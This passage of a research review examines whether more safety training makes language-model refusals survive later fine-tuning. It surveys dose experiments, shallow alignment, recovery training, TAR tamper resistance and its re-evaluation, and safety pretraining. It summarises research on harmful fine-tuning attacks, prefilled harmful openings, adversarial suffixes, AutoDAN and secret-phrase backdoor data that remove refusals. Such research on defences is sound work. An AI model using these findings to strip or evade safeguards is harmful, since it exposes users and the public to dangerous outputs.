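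When $p$ rises from 90% to 99%, the true value falls about ninefold, from 0.09 to 0.0099, while the empirical one falls a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001. A hundredfold drop can therefore mean only that the model's remaining error on those refusals has shrunk to a tenth. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) gives a more general warning, that the two versions agree only under strong assumptions that real models are unlikely to meet. (Max Springer and colleagues' experiments also used fixed safe answers, so the same caution applies to them.)

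The 100 prompts also came from the same set of about 10,000 that Guo and colleagues had used for safety training. The released Llama would often have refused those prompts, but in its own words, so its gradient on GPT-4o's wording would be large. Five epochs of training on that wording would shrink the gradient even if the model had learned nothing new about when to refuse. Prompts held out from training would give a fairer measurement.

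The later rise in the last layer is harder to dismiss. Benign fine-tuning made the refusals less likely, and this larger error would normally raise the gradients throughout the network. The middle layers instead became flatter, so something specific to the last layers probably did change.

Even if the initial flattening was real, it gave little protection. Under the quadratic formula for safety loss, a model a hundred times flatter could move ten times as far before losing the same amount of safety. Yet 25 updates raised the ASR of Llama with 10,000 extra refusals from 0% to about 60%. Sharpness at the starting point is evidently a poor predictor of what happens after further updates, which is a problem for any prediction based on it, including the fourth-power law.

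*Antibody* (2026) describes a defence that flattens a different loss, the loss on harmful answers, so that training on those answers has less effect. A model's loss could be flat on refusals and still steep on harmful answers, so Guo and colleagues' sharpness measurements are weak evidence of how well their models would withstand harmful fine-tuning.

### Refusals overridden at the last layer

Guo and colleagues next examined the models' internal states on a harmful request using the logit lens, which decodes the state after each layer as if it were the final one. At each layer, they compared the highest score among refusal words with the highest among compliance words. In Llama with the large dose, the refusal score was higher by the final layer. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier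 and higher.

To test cause and effect, they used activation patching. They ran the model from before benign fine-tuning and the one from after it on the same harmful prompt, then copied the internal state at one layer from one model into the other. If $m$ is the lead of refusal over compliance at the first word of the answer, the effect of a patch is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}{m_{\text{donor}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}.$$

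An effect of 1 means the patch carried over the whole difference between the models. Copying the final-layer state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the lead. The reverse patch removed the safe model's preference for refusal.

The 96.9% figure is weak evidence of where the two models differ. After the final layer, only a rescaling step and the conversion into word scores remain, so copying that layer's state must reproduce nearly all of the donor's output, wherever the difference lies. The smaller effects of patches at earlier layers are better evidence. They suggest that the fine-tuned model's late layers can turn a state that would have led to refusal into one that leads to compliance.

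*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) points to the early layers instead. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10 examples teaching absolute obedience brought the jailbreak rate to 99.8%. Freezing the three layers nearest the input reduced this to 79.6%, and freezing six reduced it to 1.15%. If only the last layers mattered, freezing the first six should not have helped so much. The two results may be compatible, because a change in the early layers can alter what the late layers do with a request. Freezing also limits how much a model can learn from 10 examples, and the two results came from different fine-tuning data.

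### Getting the refusals back

If fine-tuning overrides refusals without erasing them, they should be easy to recover. Guo and colleagues found that 10 safety examples brought the ASR back to 0% after the 100-example run, in both model families. After the 5,000-example run, 50 were enough.

One repair leaves the weights unchanged and forces the model to begin its answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". For Llama trained on 100 Alpaca examples, this cut the ASR from 85.7% to 34.85% in the version with 256 extra refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.12% in the version with 10,000. The gap between the two doses widened from 26 points to about 33. The heavily trained model often failed to start a refusal on its own but nearly always completed one when given the opening words, whereas the lightly trained model often apologised and then helped anyway.

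The larger dose may have left a deeper habit of refusal, but it may also have taught Llama to continue the phrase "I'm sorry", since GPT-4o's refusals often begin with an apology. Guo and colleagues argue that the safety knowledge must have survived, because the phrase adds none. However, almost any model is likely to follow "I'm sorry" with a refusal, whether or not the request is harmful. A test on harmless requests would show whether the models could still tell them from harmful ones.

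Over-refusal may also explain the recovery with 10 examples. The models that had trained on 5,000 examples mostly kept their general ability when Guo and colleagues repaired them. But on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 55.8% for the fully fine-tuned Llama with the large dose, and from 78.6% to 65.5% for its Qwen counterpart. The versions with the small dose did not lose accuracy on BoolQ.

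*Safety at One Shot*, which tested recovery after harmful fine-tuning, provides stronger evidence that refusals survive. Training on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 95.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 12.1% to 98.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.6% to 98.5% in Mistral-7B. Ten epochs of training on a single well-chosen refusal then cut the rates to 0%, 10.0% and 16.4%, each slightly below that model's starting level. If the one example had simply taught the models to refuse everything, all three rates should have dropped to zero.

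*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) also found that much of the safety structure survives fine-tuning. It mapped how the loss of Llama-3 8B Instruct varies as its weights are shifted slightly, before and after fine-tuning on a task. The map for harmful prompts changed by 1.46%, and the map for general data changed by 20.37%. These maps cover only a few of the billions of directions in which the weights can move, so they could miss a damaging change.

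*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) concludes that accuracy at one point in training cannot distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge. Similarly, a single ASR measurement cannot distinguish erased refusal behaviour from hidden refusal behaviour. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could recover most of the lost safety by training on a few refusal examples afterwards, but someone who removes the refusals on purpose has no reason to restore them.

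Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found a similar gap between knowledge and behaviour in a task that did not involve refusals. They continued pre-training three models on documents about a fictional shipping charter, using 1 million to 1 billion tokens, and then fine-tuned them to choose ships' crews. When every fine-tuning example was consistent with both following the charter and pursuing profit, the largest model later followed the charter 90% of the time when the two conflicted. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, although the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. Across the three models, changing the content of the fine-tuning examples affected behaviour more than changing the amount of earlier training, even by a large factor.

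### Different doses before harmful fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues used only benign fine-tuning, so they did not test the rebound that Ji and colleagues found with unsafe data. The closest test with unsafe data is by Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They started from base models, which avoids the problem of unknown earlier safety training. They trained each model on 52,000 general instructions mixed with 0, 1,000, 5,000 or about 7,700 safety examples, then fine-tuned it on 100 harmful examples.

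The table shows the share of answers that a classifier judged harmful after that fine-tuning. The sets of 1,000 and 5,000 safety examples were random samples of the full set.

| Base model | No safety examples | 1,000 | 5,000 | 7,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 75.3% | 76.3% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 82.3% | 84.0% | 78.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 85.0% | 86.3% | 82.3% | 86.3% |
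| Gemma-2-9B | 86.3% | 52.7% | 86.3% | 89.7% |

In both Llama models, 1,000 safety examples gave no protection and larger doses gave a little. But the models given larger doses were more brittle when measured by the rise in harmfulness. Llama-2-7B's harmfulness rose by 61 points with 7,700 safety examples (from 3% to 64%) and by 55 points with 1,000 (from 22% to 77%). The rise was larger with 7,700 examples because the model started from a lower rate.

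Gemma-2-9B did much worse with more safety data, and probably not because of one unlucky run. Hsiung and colleagues also trained versions on the safety examples most and least similar to the later data. All three versions with 1,000 examples ended between 49% and 54%, and all three with 5,000 ended between 85% and 89%. The researchers do not explain the increase, which did not appear when they fine-tuned the same model on ordinary data.

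More safety data helped more consistently against benign fine-tuning. After three epochs on 52,000 Alpaca examples, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 55% of the time with no safety examples, 56% with 1,000, 41% with 5,000 and 32% with 7,700. The figures for Llama-2-13B were 50%, 59%, 53% and 38%. A small dose was again worse than none and a large one better, as in Guo and colleagues' Llama results. Hsiung and colleagues give only one figure for each condition, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

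Safety training can look more favourable when it is compared with none. In *Vaccine* (2024), after fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples, Llama-2-7B was more than 30% less harmful if it had first received a single dose of safety SFT.

Differences in training data between Hsiung and colleagues' study and the rebound experiment could explain why their Llama results point in opposite directions. Hsiung and colleagues mixed the safety data with a much larger set of general instructions, which Ji and colleagues did not, and took their harmful examples from another source. They also found that safety data similar to the later fine-tuning data usually left models more harmful than the least similar data did, by up to about 10 percentage points. This fits the earlier suggestion that using one dataset for both safe and unsafe answers sped up the reversal in the rebound experiment.

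## Training for depth and training against simulated attacks

In most of the dose experiments, a larger dose meant more examples of one kind, a harmful request followed by an immediate refusal. The differences between doses were often small and sometimes in opposite directions. Some researchers have instead changed the content of the training. They have taught models to stop partway through a harmful answer, simulated harmful fine-tuning during safety training, or picked safety examples by how closely they resemble the later training data.

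In several of these tests, the kind of training mattered more than the amount usually has. But the protection tended to weaken under conditions the training had not included.

### Where safety training changes an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with their base versions one token at a time. (Xiangyu Qi is also the first author of the 2023 study of harmful fine-tuning and of a re-evaluation described below.) They took the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI and collected a harmful answer $y$ to each from a jailbroken copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position $k$ in the answer, they then computed

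$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\ \|\ \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big),$$

which measures how differently the two models would continue the same partial answer. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Qi, Panda and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. Safety training mostly changes how an answer opens, and once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

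Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers started its answer with the first 5 tokens of a harmful one, it went on to give a harmful answer 42% of the time. With the first 40 tokens, it did so 57% of the time. Conversely, base models became almost harmless when the researchers forced them to open with an apology and a refusal.

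Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model beyond the opening of its response. People who write SFT examples don't start helping with a crime and then refuse. In RL, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so there are almost no harmful continuations to penalise. More of the same training would leave the same gap.

A simple product shows why this matters for later fine-tuning. If $h_1$ is the opening of a harmful answer $h$ and $h_{>1}$ is the rest, then

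$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Suppose a base model writes the opening 50% of the time and then completes the answer 80% of the time, which makes 40% overall. Shallow training might cut the first figure to 1% and leave the second alone, for a total of 0.8%. Fine-tuning that returns the opening to 50% would then bring back the full 40%. If safety training had also cut the second figure to 5%, the same fine-tuning would bring back only 2.5%. (These figures are invented.)

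In practice, fine-tuning affects the start of a response most. When Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the first few tokens had the largest gradients and changed most, and the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. Harmless data had a similar effect. The chat model tends to open with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the answers in task datasets usually omit such phrases, so the first tokens again produce large gradients. On a dataset of dialogue summaries, the ASR reached 22.1% after 10 updates and only 25.5% after more than 600.

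### Turning back to a refusal

To make safety training deeper, Qi, Panda and colleagues built what they call safety recovery examples. Each one contains a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and then a refusal $r$. The full objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

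The first term rewards only the refusal, so the model learns to switch to refusing without learning to write the harmful part. The second term uses ordinary instructions $x'$ with the model's own earlier answers $y'$ to preserve its other behaviour. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2.

Meta has not published its safety data, so the researchers could not train Llama-2 this way from the start. Instead, they trained the finished chat model for ten more epochs on 256 safety examples. They set $k$ to zero half of the time, which makes an ordinary refusal, and otherwise to a random number from 1 to 100.

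The training cut the rate of harmful answers with 40 harmful tokens in place from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The researchers then fine-tuned the original chat model and the new version on the same six datasets. The table gives the ASR after fine-tuning, first with the learning rate at full strength from the start, then with a learning rate that rises gradually over the first ten steps.

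| Later fine-tuning data | Original, full start | Recovery-trained, full start | Original, gradual start | Recovery-trained, gradual start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 89.4% | 51.5% |
| Examples of absolute obedience | 79.5% | 53.9% | 44.8% | 37.0% |
| Harmful answers tied to a secret phrase | 90.9% | 80.0% | 80.5% | 83.6% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
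| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| School maths | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 0.9% |

With a full start, the recovery-trained model was safer in every row. The 34-point improvement after 100 harmful examples is larger than any that Guo and colleagues got from 10,000 ordinary refusals, but the model still answered 55% of harmful requests, so it was not safe.

When training on benign data starts gradually, much of the improvement disappears. The original model then ended at 3.8% after training on dialogue summaries, and its summaries were just as good. Most of the damage in that case came from the abrupt first few steps, so a customer who starts gradually gets most of the benefit without changing the safety training.

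The experiment also lacks a control that would separate the effect of the kind of safety training from the effect of its amount. The recovery-trained model received 256 extra safety examples and the original received none, but there was no third version trained on 256 plain refusals. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that such a version might have done worse than the original, because adding 256 refusals usually had that effect in their experiments. But they used other models, and their training included nothing like the ordinary instructions that made up four-fifths of each batch here. Those instructions might account for some of the durability.

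An experiment on the later fine-tuning gives better evidence for the diagnosis. Qi, Panda and colleagues penalised changes to the first five tokens heavily and changes to the rest lightly. With this uneven penalty, the original chat model's ASR was 4.6% after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. A light penalty on every token left it at 86.2%, so most of the reduction came from protecting the first five tokens. A heavy penalty on every token brought ASR down to 0.5%, but the model could then barely learn. When trained on school maths, it scored 2.1%, against 37.4% with the uneven penalty. The method helps a company that runs fine-tuning for its customers, but not a developer that has published the weights, since anyone who has them can fine-tune without the penalty.

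### Fifty steps on ordinary data

A later test showed that the recovery habit can itself be brittle. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (October 2025), Zhang, Estornell and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune a version of Gemma-2-9B with this kind of deep training on Alpaca. They started the model's reply with the first 100 tokens of a harmful answer and checked for a refusal in the next 50. The model refused about 90% of the time before fine-tuning and about 10% of the time after about 50 steps.

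This does not contradict the table above, because the two tests measure different things. Qi, Panda and colleagues let the model answer from the beginning, while Zhang and colleagues tested only whether it would turn back from an answer already in progress. A model could lose that second ability and still open with a refusal. (Zhang and colleagues also had a rival method to promote, and they detected refusals by keywords.)

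The result makes it less clear why recovery training helped. On the two-factor account, it helps because the second factor stays low even after fine-tuning has restored the harmful opening. If 50 steps on ordinary data can undo most of the change to the second factor, then either something else explains the lasting benefit on dialogue summaries, or the trained habit must survive fine-tuning better in Llama-2 than in Gemma. Nobody seems to have measured both factors in one model before and after fine-tuning.

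The deeply trained Gemma also refused less often as the number of harmful tokens already in place increased. With 500 in place, it refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the test set, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3% of the time. The training therefore still had an effect well past 100 tokens, but a much weaker one.

Zhang and colleagues' own method does not change the model's weights. At intervals during an answer, it inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and reads the model's internal state there with a simple classifier. After 1,000 steps of benign fine-tuning, the classifier still detected more than 99% of harmful answers at a depth of 100 tokens. The model's internal state evidently still encoded that the text was harmful even when the model no longer refused, which fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning often suppresses refusals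 without erasing them.

### Rehearsing the attack

Recovery examples prepare a model for a harmful opening. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to prepare it for harmful fine-tuning. Their method, TAR (short for tampering attack resistance), starts from a model that already has ordinary safeguards and repeats the following round many times:

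1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for up to 64 steps.
2. At points along the way, check how well the safeguard has survived in the copy, and compute the change in weights that would make it survive better.
3. Throw the copy away and apply that change to the original model, together with a second change that protects its general ability.

In symbols, with $A$ standing for a simulated attack from the training set $\mathcal{A}$, the objective is

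$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{A \in \mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The first loss is computed on the weights after the attack, $A(\theta)$, whereas ordinary safety training computes its loss only on $\theta$. For refusals, $L_{\text{TR}}$ is the DPO loss, which is low when the attacked copy is still more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer. The second loss rises if the model gets worse at ordinary text or its internal states drift.

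TAR resembles sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), but it replaces SAM's single loss-increasing step with a period of harmful fine-tuning. SAM flattens the loss in whichever direction is locally worst, while TAR targets the directions an attacker would take.

For refusals, the benefit was modest. After five kinds of harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average ASR of 72.5%, and the version with TAR had 63.9% (the text of the paper gives 61.7%). The TAR version was also worse at conversation, scoring 6.3 out of 10 on a test where the original scored 8.1.

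Tamirisa and colleagues had far better results with a different safeguard, which stops a model from using specialist knowledge related to weapons. They tested it with multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. On the biology questions, the unprotected model scored 70.5%. The TAR version scored 28.1% before any attack and averaged 35.2% across 26 fine-tuning attacks, most 500 steps long. A version with the same initial safeguard but no rehearsals scored 27.3% before the attacks and averaged 61.6% after them. This is clear evidence that the kind of training matters, because the two versions looked equally safe before the attacks but differed greatly in durability.

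More intensive rehearsal gave more protection. Lengthening the simulated attacks from 8 steps to 64 made the safeguard hold out for longer. Raising the weight $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ from 1 to 4 cut the average score after attacks from 39.9% to 35.2%, but it also cut the general knowledge score from 62.5% to 54.7%. The unprotected model scored 67.3% on general knowledge. However, these tests varied the intensity of rehearsal, and the safeguard was not refusal.

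Fine-tuning the protected model on economics raised its economics score by 5 points and left its biology score at about 30%, so TAR had not made the model impossible to train.

### The same defence under other conditions

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the released biology version of TAR. They left out the refusal version because even its developers had reported only a marginal benefit. The safeguard often failed when test conditions differed slightly from those of the original evaluation, and sometimes when the same test was simply repeated. The model's score could return almost to its unprotected level. The score also recovered after fine-tuning on data that did not contain the restricted knowledge, so TAR seems to have hidden that knowledge rather than removed it.

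They also objected to averaging results across attacks, because an attacker needs only one that works. An early version of the TAR paper reported the mean over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on a single approach. Qi, Wei and colleagues grant that such defences may make attacks harder, and that protection against accidental damage would be worth having in itself.

Tamirisa and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They had found restricted material in the data meant to preserve general ability, so they retrained the models without it. They also traced some of the problems to a software bug that made the tests present data in orders the model had already seen in training. After they fixed the bug, resistance to 500 steps of fine-tuning held up across different orders, but resistance to 1,000 steps varied. In the revised paper, they therefore describe resistance to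 hundreds of steps rather than thousands.

Gaps like the one between those figures are common in this field. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best result in outside testing was several hundred steps.

Their own tests in 2026 also went badly for TAR. Against attackers who searched for effective settings, a released TAR model reduced the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.18 on a hard test of general knowledge, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model, and only part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves, average harmfulness after malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and did not fall on two others.

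Other defences did not improve on this. Four of them, including Booster and a 2025 method called SDD, left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on both chat models tested. Two more removed most of the general knowledge in the Llama models and still did not keep harmfulness below 0.70. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters dangerous material out of the pre-training data.

### Safety examples that resemble the later data

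Recovery training and TAR change the form of safety training. Hsiung and colleagues kept the usual form, a request followed by a refusal, but changed the examples. They expected later fine-tuning to weaken refusals faster when its data resembled the safety data.

To measure resemblance, they turned each example $z$ into a vector $f(z)$, the internal state of a model at the end of the answer. The similarity of a safety example $z'$ to a later dataset $D$ is the average cosine of the angle between their vectors:

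$$s(z') = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{z \in D} \frac{f(z)\cdot f(z')}{\|f(z)\|\,\|f(z')\|}.$$

From about 7,700 safety examples, they selected the 1,000 or 5,000 most similar to each later dataset and the 1,000 or 5,000 least similar. They trained Llama-2 base models on each selection, together with the same 52,000 general instructions as before. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, first for the model trained on the most similar examples and then for the one trained on the least similar.

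| Later fine-tuning data | 7B, 1,000 examples | 7B, 5,000 examples | 13B, 1,000 examples | 13B, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 / 21.3 | 7.0 / 6.7 | 30.0 / 24.7 | 16.7 / 10.3 |
| 100 lists from Alpaca | 78.3 / 76.7 | 74.3 / 71.7 | 78.7 / 71.0 | 70.3 / 67.3 |
| 100 harmful examples | 76.7 / 76.3 | 67.0 / 69.7 | 89.3 / 77.7 | 80.7 / 76.3 |
| Alpaca | 48.3 / 45.3 | 44.7 / 39.7 | 56.0 / 50.3 | 52.8 / 48.7 |
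| Dialogue summaries | 55.0 / 47.7 | 39.0 / 35.7 | 85.7 / 77.0 | 80.3 / 70.0 |

The least similar examples produced the safer model after later fine-tuning in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The paper's headline reduction of up to 10.33 percentage points (written as "10.33%") matches the result for the larger model after fine-tuning on dialogue summaries. The gap was slightly larger, at 11.7 points, after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples.

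The direction is consistent, but the effect on durability is smaller than the headline result suggests. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the final gap averaged 6.9 points, but a gap of nearly 6 points existed before any later fine-tuning, so the least similar examples had mostly made that model safer to begin with. The 7-billion-parameter versions started level, and their final gap averaged 2.6 points, which is well within the noise of single runs.

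The amount of data mattered at least as much. Increasing the number of randomly chosen examples from 1,000 to 5,000 lowered final harmfulness by an average of about 10 points in the smaller model and about 5 in the larger. The full set of 7,700 did better than the 5,000 least similar examples in seven of eight comparisons, even though it also contained the most similar ones. Discarding similar examples would therefore probably make a model less safe.

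Hsiung and colleagues attribute the effect to overlap, arguing that if two datasets activate the same parts of a network, training on the second overwrites what the network learned from the first. Lu and colleagues explain over-refusal similarly, as an update for one prompt carrying over to others that the model represents in a similar way. A lack of variety could also be responsible, since the examples most similar to a given dataset are probably similar to one another. A narrow set of refusals may be easier to reverse, as Huang, Chen and Dong's theory predicts. It may also protect less well from the start, which would account for the early gap in the larger model.

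The researchers suggest that companies selling fine-tuning could compare a customer's data with the safety data used to train several models, then offer the model with the least overlap. They also recommend keeping safety data private, since an attacker who has it could pick fine-tuning data to match.

### Protection where the training was

TAR's development shows that protection can depend closely on which attacks are rehearsed in training. One type of attack repeatedly broke early versions, raising the biology score to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of that attack to the rehearsals, the score after the full-length attack fell to 29.7%. The average score across all 26 attacks fell much less, from 44.9% to 35.2%.

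Training for one threat can even leave a model weaker against another. Representation rerouting disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful requests and protects well against jailbreak prompts. But when Tamirisa and colleagues tested it on the same Llama-3-8B-Instruct model, the version with this extra safety training had an average ASR of 84.8% after harmful fine-tuning, 12 points higher than the version without it. Zhang and colleagues found that recovery training did not help against AutoDAN, a method that rewrites harmful requests to get round refusals. The deeply trained Gemma failed 94% of the time and the ordinary one 92%.

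Narrow coverage is therefore a form of brittleness too, and more training of the same kind may not fix it. Ten times as many examples of refusing at the start of an answer still include none of switching to a refusal partway through, and neither kind of example prepares a model for a change to its weights. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, a variant of TAR, like Booster, helped against a weakened attack but not against the full-strength one.

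In Hsiung and colleagues' study, the safety examples most similar to the later fine-tuning data gave no protection, and the safety training did not simulate how that data would change the model. TAR's training simulated such changes and taught the model to withstand them.

Coverage is a more realistic aim against accidents than against attackers. A developer can guess most of what ordinary customers will do, such as summarising text or answering questions in a house style, and train the model for it, but an attacker can look for whatever the developer left out. Qi, Wei and colleagues suggest that developers state exactly which conditions a defence has withstood, and they compare this to the ratings on safes. A TL-15 rating means only that the safe can hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common tools.

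## Starting safety training during pre-training

The experiments that varied the amount of safety training all added it after pre-training, when the models had learned most of what they knew from ordinary text. A developer can start earlier by changing the pre-training text. If fine-tuned models drift back towards what they learned in pre-training, as Ji and colleagues argue, safe behaviour learned at that stage should be harder to remove.

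*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of one model that differed in when safety data first appeared in pre-training. Versions with safety data generally retained safety better under benign fine-tuning than a version without it, but the version with the most safety data was not always the safest.

### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

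The safety data came from Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and treated it according to its score:

- Text that scored 0 stayed as it was.
- For text that scored 1 to 3, a Llama model wrote a new version that kept the facts and explained the harm. It turned a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.
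- Text that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and the assistant refuses and gives a reason. The researchers also turned these dialogues into articles on ethics, which they call moral education.

They also inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful text, so the model would learn to associate the tag with harm. This makes it possible to generate answers with a method called SafeBeam. The model keeps several partial answers at once and extends each with likely next tokens. It then checks how likely the warning tag is to come next in each candidate, discards the half where the tag is most likely, and continues with the most probable of the rest.

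Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different data mixes, then gave them all nearly the same instruction tuning, which included refusals. The tuned models had similarly low attack success rates (ASR). The researchers then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In the table, each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above.

| Pre-training data | ASR after maths fine-tuning |
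|---|---|
| Ordinary web mix | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tags and SafeBeam | about 8% |

Because the models started with similar ASRs, they rank in much the same order by rise in ASR as by final ASR, which avoids a problem in many of the dose experiments. The model trained only on safe text did worst. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful content cannot learn how to respond to it.

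Each later row adds both more safety data and a new kind of it, so we can't tell from the table which of the two helped. Maini and colleagues tested the effect of quantity more directly by inserting the tags at 3%, 5% or 10% of positions. The 5% rate gave the lowest ASR after fine-tuning, and doubling it to 10% made the model less durable. The paper reports only the ranking of the three rates.

They also tried adding the tags only during instruction tuning. The ASR after maths fine-tuning was then about 30%, compared with 8% when the tags were added in pre-training. They conclude that the tags have to be added early. But the model with late tags had standard pre-training, so it also lacked the rewritten text, the refusal dialogues and the moral education. Compared with otherwise similar models, tags and SafeBeam lowered the ASR by about 12 points when the tags were added early and about 9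 when they were added late. Most of the gap between 8% and 30% may therefore come from the other data.

### Four starting points

Sam and colleagues used the same model size and data, with 600 billion tokens of pre-training. Their models switched from safe text alone to the full safety mix after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. A fourth model, the 100% condition, never switched. They ran one set of experiments with warning tags and another with only the rewritten and refusal data.

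They tested each model three times: straight after pre-training, after instruction tuning, and after one further epoch on GSM8K. They also attacked the models with adversarial suffixes, strings of text optimised to make a model begin its answer with "Sure". The table gives the safest starting points in each test, first with ordinary sampling and then with SafeBeam.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
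|---|---|---|
| After pre-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After maths fine-tuning | 0% or 20% | 0% |
| Adversarial suffixes | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The paper plots the attack success rates without listing them. Maini and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the scale, since their full mix and safe-only mix closely match the 0% and 100% conditions, respectively. Without tags, the attack success rate after maths fine-tuning was 20.0% for the full mix and 43.8% for the safe-only mix.

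The paper is inconsistent about the best starting point. It is given as 20% or 60% in the summary of results under ordinary sampling, 0% or 20% in the caption for the fine-tuned models, and roughly 20% in the text on those same models. Only 20% is consistent with all three. The differences between starting points may also be partly noise, because the error ranges appear to come from sampling answers five times from one model, not from repeating the pre-training.

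Someone who has downloaded a model can simply switch SafeBeam off, so for published weights the results under ordinary sampling are the relevant ones.

Starting safety training earlier did not make the models noticeably less useful. Under ordinary sampling, models that started earlier complied slightly more often with harmless requests from Alpaca. With SafeBeam they refused slightly more often, but their answers were more helpful when they did comply. Alpaca is an easy test of over-refusal because few of its requests sound alarming. Maini and colleagues used a harder test, with 300 harmless requests on sensitive topics, and found that their full mix did not increase refusals there. Models trained on that mix also scored about as well on nine standard ability tests as models trained on the ordinary web mix.

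Sam and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell safe text from harmful text using the models' internal states. The classifiers did best on models that had started safety training earliest, especially with tags. Clearer separation between safe and harmful text might help refusals last, since Lu and colleagues trace over-refusal to models that represent harmful and harmless prompts too similarly. But it doesn't guarantee that refusals will last, because Zhang and colleagues' classifier still worked on a model that had mostly stopped refusing.

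### An earlier start or more data?

Sam and colleagues acknowledge that the models that started safety training earlier also trained on more safety data. The 0% model trained on the safety mix for all 600 billion tokens, the 20% model for 480 billion and the 60% model for 240 billion. If the 0% model's safe behaviour lasts longer than the 60% model's, the cause could be the earlier start or the 2.5 times as much safety data.

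One could separate the two by adjusting the share of safety data so that every model receives the same amount, say 24 billion tokens. The share would be 4% for a model that starts safety training at the beginning of pre-training, 5% for one that starts 20% of the way through, and 10% for one that starts 60% of the way through. Any remaining difference would come from timing or from how concentrated the data was.

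Even with this problem, the results count against the idea that more is always better. The 0% model had the earliest start and the most safety data, so if both always helped, it should have been the safest in every test. Under ordinary sampling it was not the safest after pre-training or after instruction tuning, and with SafeBeam it resisted adversarial suffixes much less well than the models that started at 20% or 60%. Unless the differences are noise, either the extra data or the early start must have made the model less safe in some tests. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning general language and facts from safe text first.

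However, the results do not suggest that a larger dose makes refusals more brittle under benign fine-tuning. An early start did best on that test, which is also the one closest to the question of durability. Every model that received safety data kept training on it until the end of pre-training, so the experiment does not show how well the effects of early safety data last if the developer stops adding it.

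### Knowledge the model never had

Deleting harmful text made Maini and colleagues' model less safe but gave unusually strong protection in *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers had different goals. *Deep Ignorance* tried to keep models from learning specialist facts related to biological threats, whereas Maini and colleagues wanted a model to refuse harmful requests in general.

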